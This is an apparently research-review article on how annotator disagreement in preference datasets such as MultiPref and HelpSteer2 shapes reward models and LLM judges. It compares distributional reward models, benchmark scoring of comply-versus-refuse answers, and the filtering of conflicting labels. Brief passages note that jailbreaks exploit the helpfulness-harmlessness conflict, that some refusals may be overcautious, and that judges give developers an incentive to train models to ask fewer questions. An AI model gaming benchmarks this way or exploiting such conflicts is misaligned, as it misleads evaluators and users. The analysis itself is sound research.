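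The rule also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 60% pretended to like B least, B's average would fall to 40% and A would come first. An annotator paid by the task may not care enough to do this, but voters on a public leaderboard have more at stake.

Dumoulin and colleagues show that pooling annotators' choices can produce a result nobody likes. In their simulation, one annotator likes iced coffee and another likes hot coffee, but the dataset doesn't record who made each choice. Many comparisons split nearly 50/50 because the annotators' preferences are strong and opposite. A model trained as if one person had made all the choices learns to serve lukewarm coffee.

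Dumoulin and colleagues repeated the test with sentences. One simulated annotator preferred short sentences and the other preferred long ones. A model trained on their pooled choices wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator's own model did. When a single simulated annotator liked both short and long sentences but not medium ones, training produced the right mixture, so the problem came from pooling the two annotators. In the coffee example, the researchers separated the annotators without knowing who had made which choice, but the same approach failed with the sentences.

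These annotators were simulated, and real ones are unlikely to be so neatly opposed. But length is the most common cause of disagreement in the data that Zhang and colleagues analysed, so a similar compromise between the two career answers is plausible, and it might be too long for someone who wants a list and too brief to comfort anyone.

### How reward models treat divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested this on real judgements by training reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, holding out 500 pairs from each for testing. A cautious model would give two responses similar scores when annotators favoured opposite sides. For one model, trained to predict average helpfulness scores on HelpSteer2, the gap between the two scores was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they diverged, and 1.34 when they had significant preferences in both directions. On pairs that most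 annotators called a tie, the gap was only 0.86.

The gap for diverging pairs was about halfway between those for agreed wins and for ties, and it was wider when people disagreed most strongly. Favouring one response isn't always a mistake, because a divided pair can still have a clear majority. But someone who sees only the scores can't tell which pairs were contested.

Training a Bradley-Terry model on every judgement, rather than on majority labels, did not make it better at distinguishing divided pairs from pairs with a clear winner. Its predictions became less confident on both kinds of pair. On MultiPref pairs with a clear winner, the average probability it gave the higher-scored response fell from 0.79 to 0.67.

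Zhang and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well models identify pairs on which people diverge. Each model ranks pairs by predicted disagreement, and AUROC is the chance that a diverging pair ranks above one on which people agree. Guessing gives 0.5. For ordinary reward models, they treated a small gap between the two responses' scores as a sign of disagreement.

They compared these with models that predict a distribution. One kind predicts an average score and a spread for each response, as in a bell curve. It can be trained on the winner alone, as in the method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, or on whether annotators marked a tie, a slight preference or a significant one. Another kind predicts what share of annotators would give a response each score from 1 to 5, and predicts disagreement when both 1 and 5 are likely.

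| Reward model | Correct winner, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Correct winner, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every judgement | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Average and spread, from winners | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Average and spread, from strength and ties | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
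| Shares of each score | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best distributional models improved AUROC by about 0.16 on both datasets. The model that learned from strength and ties also picked the winner as often as the ordinary ones, so keeping the disagreement cost nothing in accuracy. It did better than the version trained on winners alone, as one would expect if a bare choice hides whether people are mildly inclined or sharply divided. (The two versions also differ in how they treat similar responses, so strength may not explain the whole gap.)

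An AUROC of 0.648 is still modest. Given one diverging pair and one agreed pair, the model would identify the diverging one about 65% of the time. Its scores could help a project choose which pairs to send to more annotators, but using them to delete pairs would remove many that people agree on.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the spread can also help against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's data, in which some workers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labelling which judgements were which. The predicted spread was wide where the two aims conflicted, and jailbreaks often exploit this conflict. When the researchers marked responses down for a wide spread, the jailbroken response got the higher score much less often.

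### LLM judges and contested answers

An LLM judge can also declare a tie, but it does not do so reliably when annotators disagree. Zhang and colleagues used a standard prompt from Arena-Hard, an automatic benchmark. On MultiPref, the judge named a winner for 73.1% of the pairs on which annotators agreed and 73.8% of those on which they diverged. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner less often when annotators diverged (57.3%) than when they agreed (64.6%), but not on the pairs with significant preferences in both directions (65.0%).

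When annotators were divided over whether a model should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge favoured the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. When both responses refused, it preferred refusals that suggested a solution or professional help to refusals that only said the model could not comply.

This can penalise a company for having a consistent policy. Zhang and colleagues used their distributional model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built on real requests and scored by an LLM judge. Twenty-one of them involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the judge preferred the complying response every time. In six cases, the request was unclear and one model asked the user what they meant. The judge preferred the other model's response in five of these. Some of the refusals may have been overcautious, and six cases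 are very few. But a developer who wanted a better score would have a reason to train the model to ask fewer questions, whatever its users preferred.

Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. That would make the scores fairer to models with different policies, but the benchmark would no longer cover how models handle contested requests. Reporting results on those prompts separately would keep that coverage without making the general scores less fair.

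### The case for removing conflicting labels

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) has the strongest results for removing conflict. The researchers collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million. In the first stage, people checked labels with search engines and other tools, and LLM judges labelled similar pairs using the human decisions as examples. The researchers then trained a reward model on these labels, looked for pairs it got wrong, collected more like them and repeated the process eight times.

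In the second stage, software did all the sorting. A pair could stay if its existing label matched the reward model's prediction; otherwise, LLM judges decided. The researchers also trained a second reward model only on labels that people had verified, and used it to check the rest.

The best model trained on the 26 million pairs averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks with 8 billion parameters, while the strongest earlier open reward model in the comparison averaged 73.8 with 70 billion. In a test on a smaller version of the collection, adding filtered pairs improved on the starting model, but adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not.

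Liu and colleagues then swapped the winner and loser in discarded pairs and added the pairs back. The average rose to 88.6, which suggests that many of the original labels were wrong, at least by the benchmarks' standards. If these pairs had mostly been matters of taste with opinion evenly divided, reversing them should have taught the model little.

But most of the discarded labels probably did not come from people. Liu and colleagues put all the pairs with human labels into the first stage, which produced only about 1 million pairs. The second stage used the remaining tens of millions, and language models label much of the public preference data. Removing a bad machine label is different from removing the label of a person who prefers a kinder answer.

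The standard is also partly circular, since a label gets an extra check only if it contradicts the current reward model. A mistake shared by the reward model and the original label would go uncaught. Still, the model did well on a benchmark of real human preferences and on questions with correct answers, scoring 77.3 compared with 64.2 for the best earlier open reward model. The filtering therefore did not stop the model from predicting what people usually choose.

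The model did less well on the "Ties" part of RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model treats several equally valid answers alike. It scored 81.2, behind several models that it beat overall, the best of which scored 90.6. An older Skywork model of the same size scored 74.1, so the new training did not lower the Ties score.

In a smaller experiment, Liu and colleagues had the same people check labels under three conditions, then trained a reward model on each set. From a starting score of 71.0, the model gained 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, which is within the 0.6 points by which the three sets differed anyway. It gained 1.1 points when they also had a description of the task and guidelines written for that pair, and 3.2 when they could also use search engines and other tools. Much of the benefit of curation may therefore come from helping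 annotators find the right answer, and such help is most useful for pairs that have a right answer.

Designers can also give doubtful judgements less weight instead of deleting them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests giving less weight to annotators who contradict themselves and to items on which answers vary, or making the reward model less certain about such items. It also distinguishes two reasons for uncertainty: people may hold real but opposite preferences, or their answers may be too unreliable to show any preference. There is good reason to discount their answers only in the second case.

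*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) tests a weighting method on MultiPref and the unfiltered HelpSteer2 judgements. The method jointly estimates the true label of each pair and the reliability of each annotator, then uses both in training. The researchers report that it produced more robust and better aligned models than methods that treat all pairs as equally valid, but they tested it only on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

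Estimating one true label per pair is reasonable if annotators differ mainly in how careful they are, but if they differ in taste, it may make the minority look unreliable. In the divided population above, the 30% who want B are as consistent as everyone else but usually disagree with the majority. Halving their weight would raise the pooled share for A from 0.68 to 0.79 and the score gap from 0.75 to 1.33, so the model would favour A more strongly even though the annotators' preferences had not changed.

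Repeated judgements would show whether annotators who disagree with the majority are careless, and annotator IDs would show whether they are the same people each time. MultiPref includes IDs, so researchers can at least look for annotators who are consistently in the minority. HelpSteer2 does not, so its users cannot tell whether a vote against the majority came from someone who often disagrees or someone who did so once.
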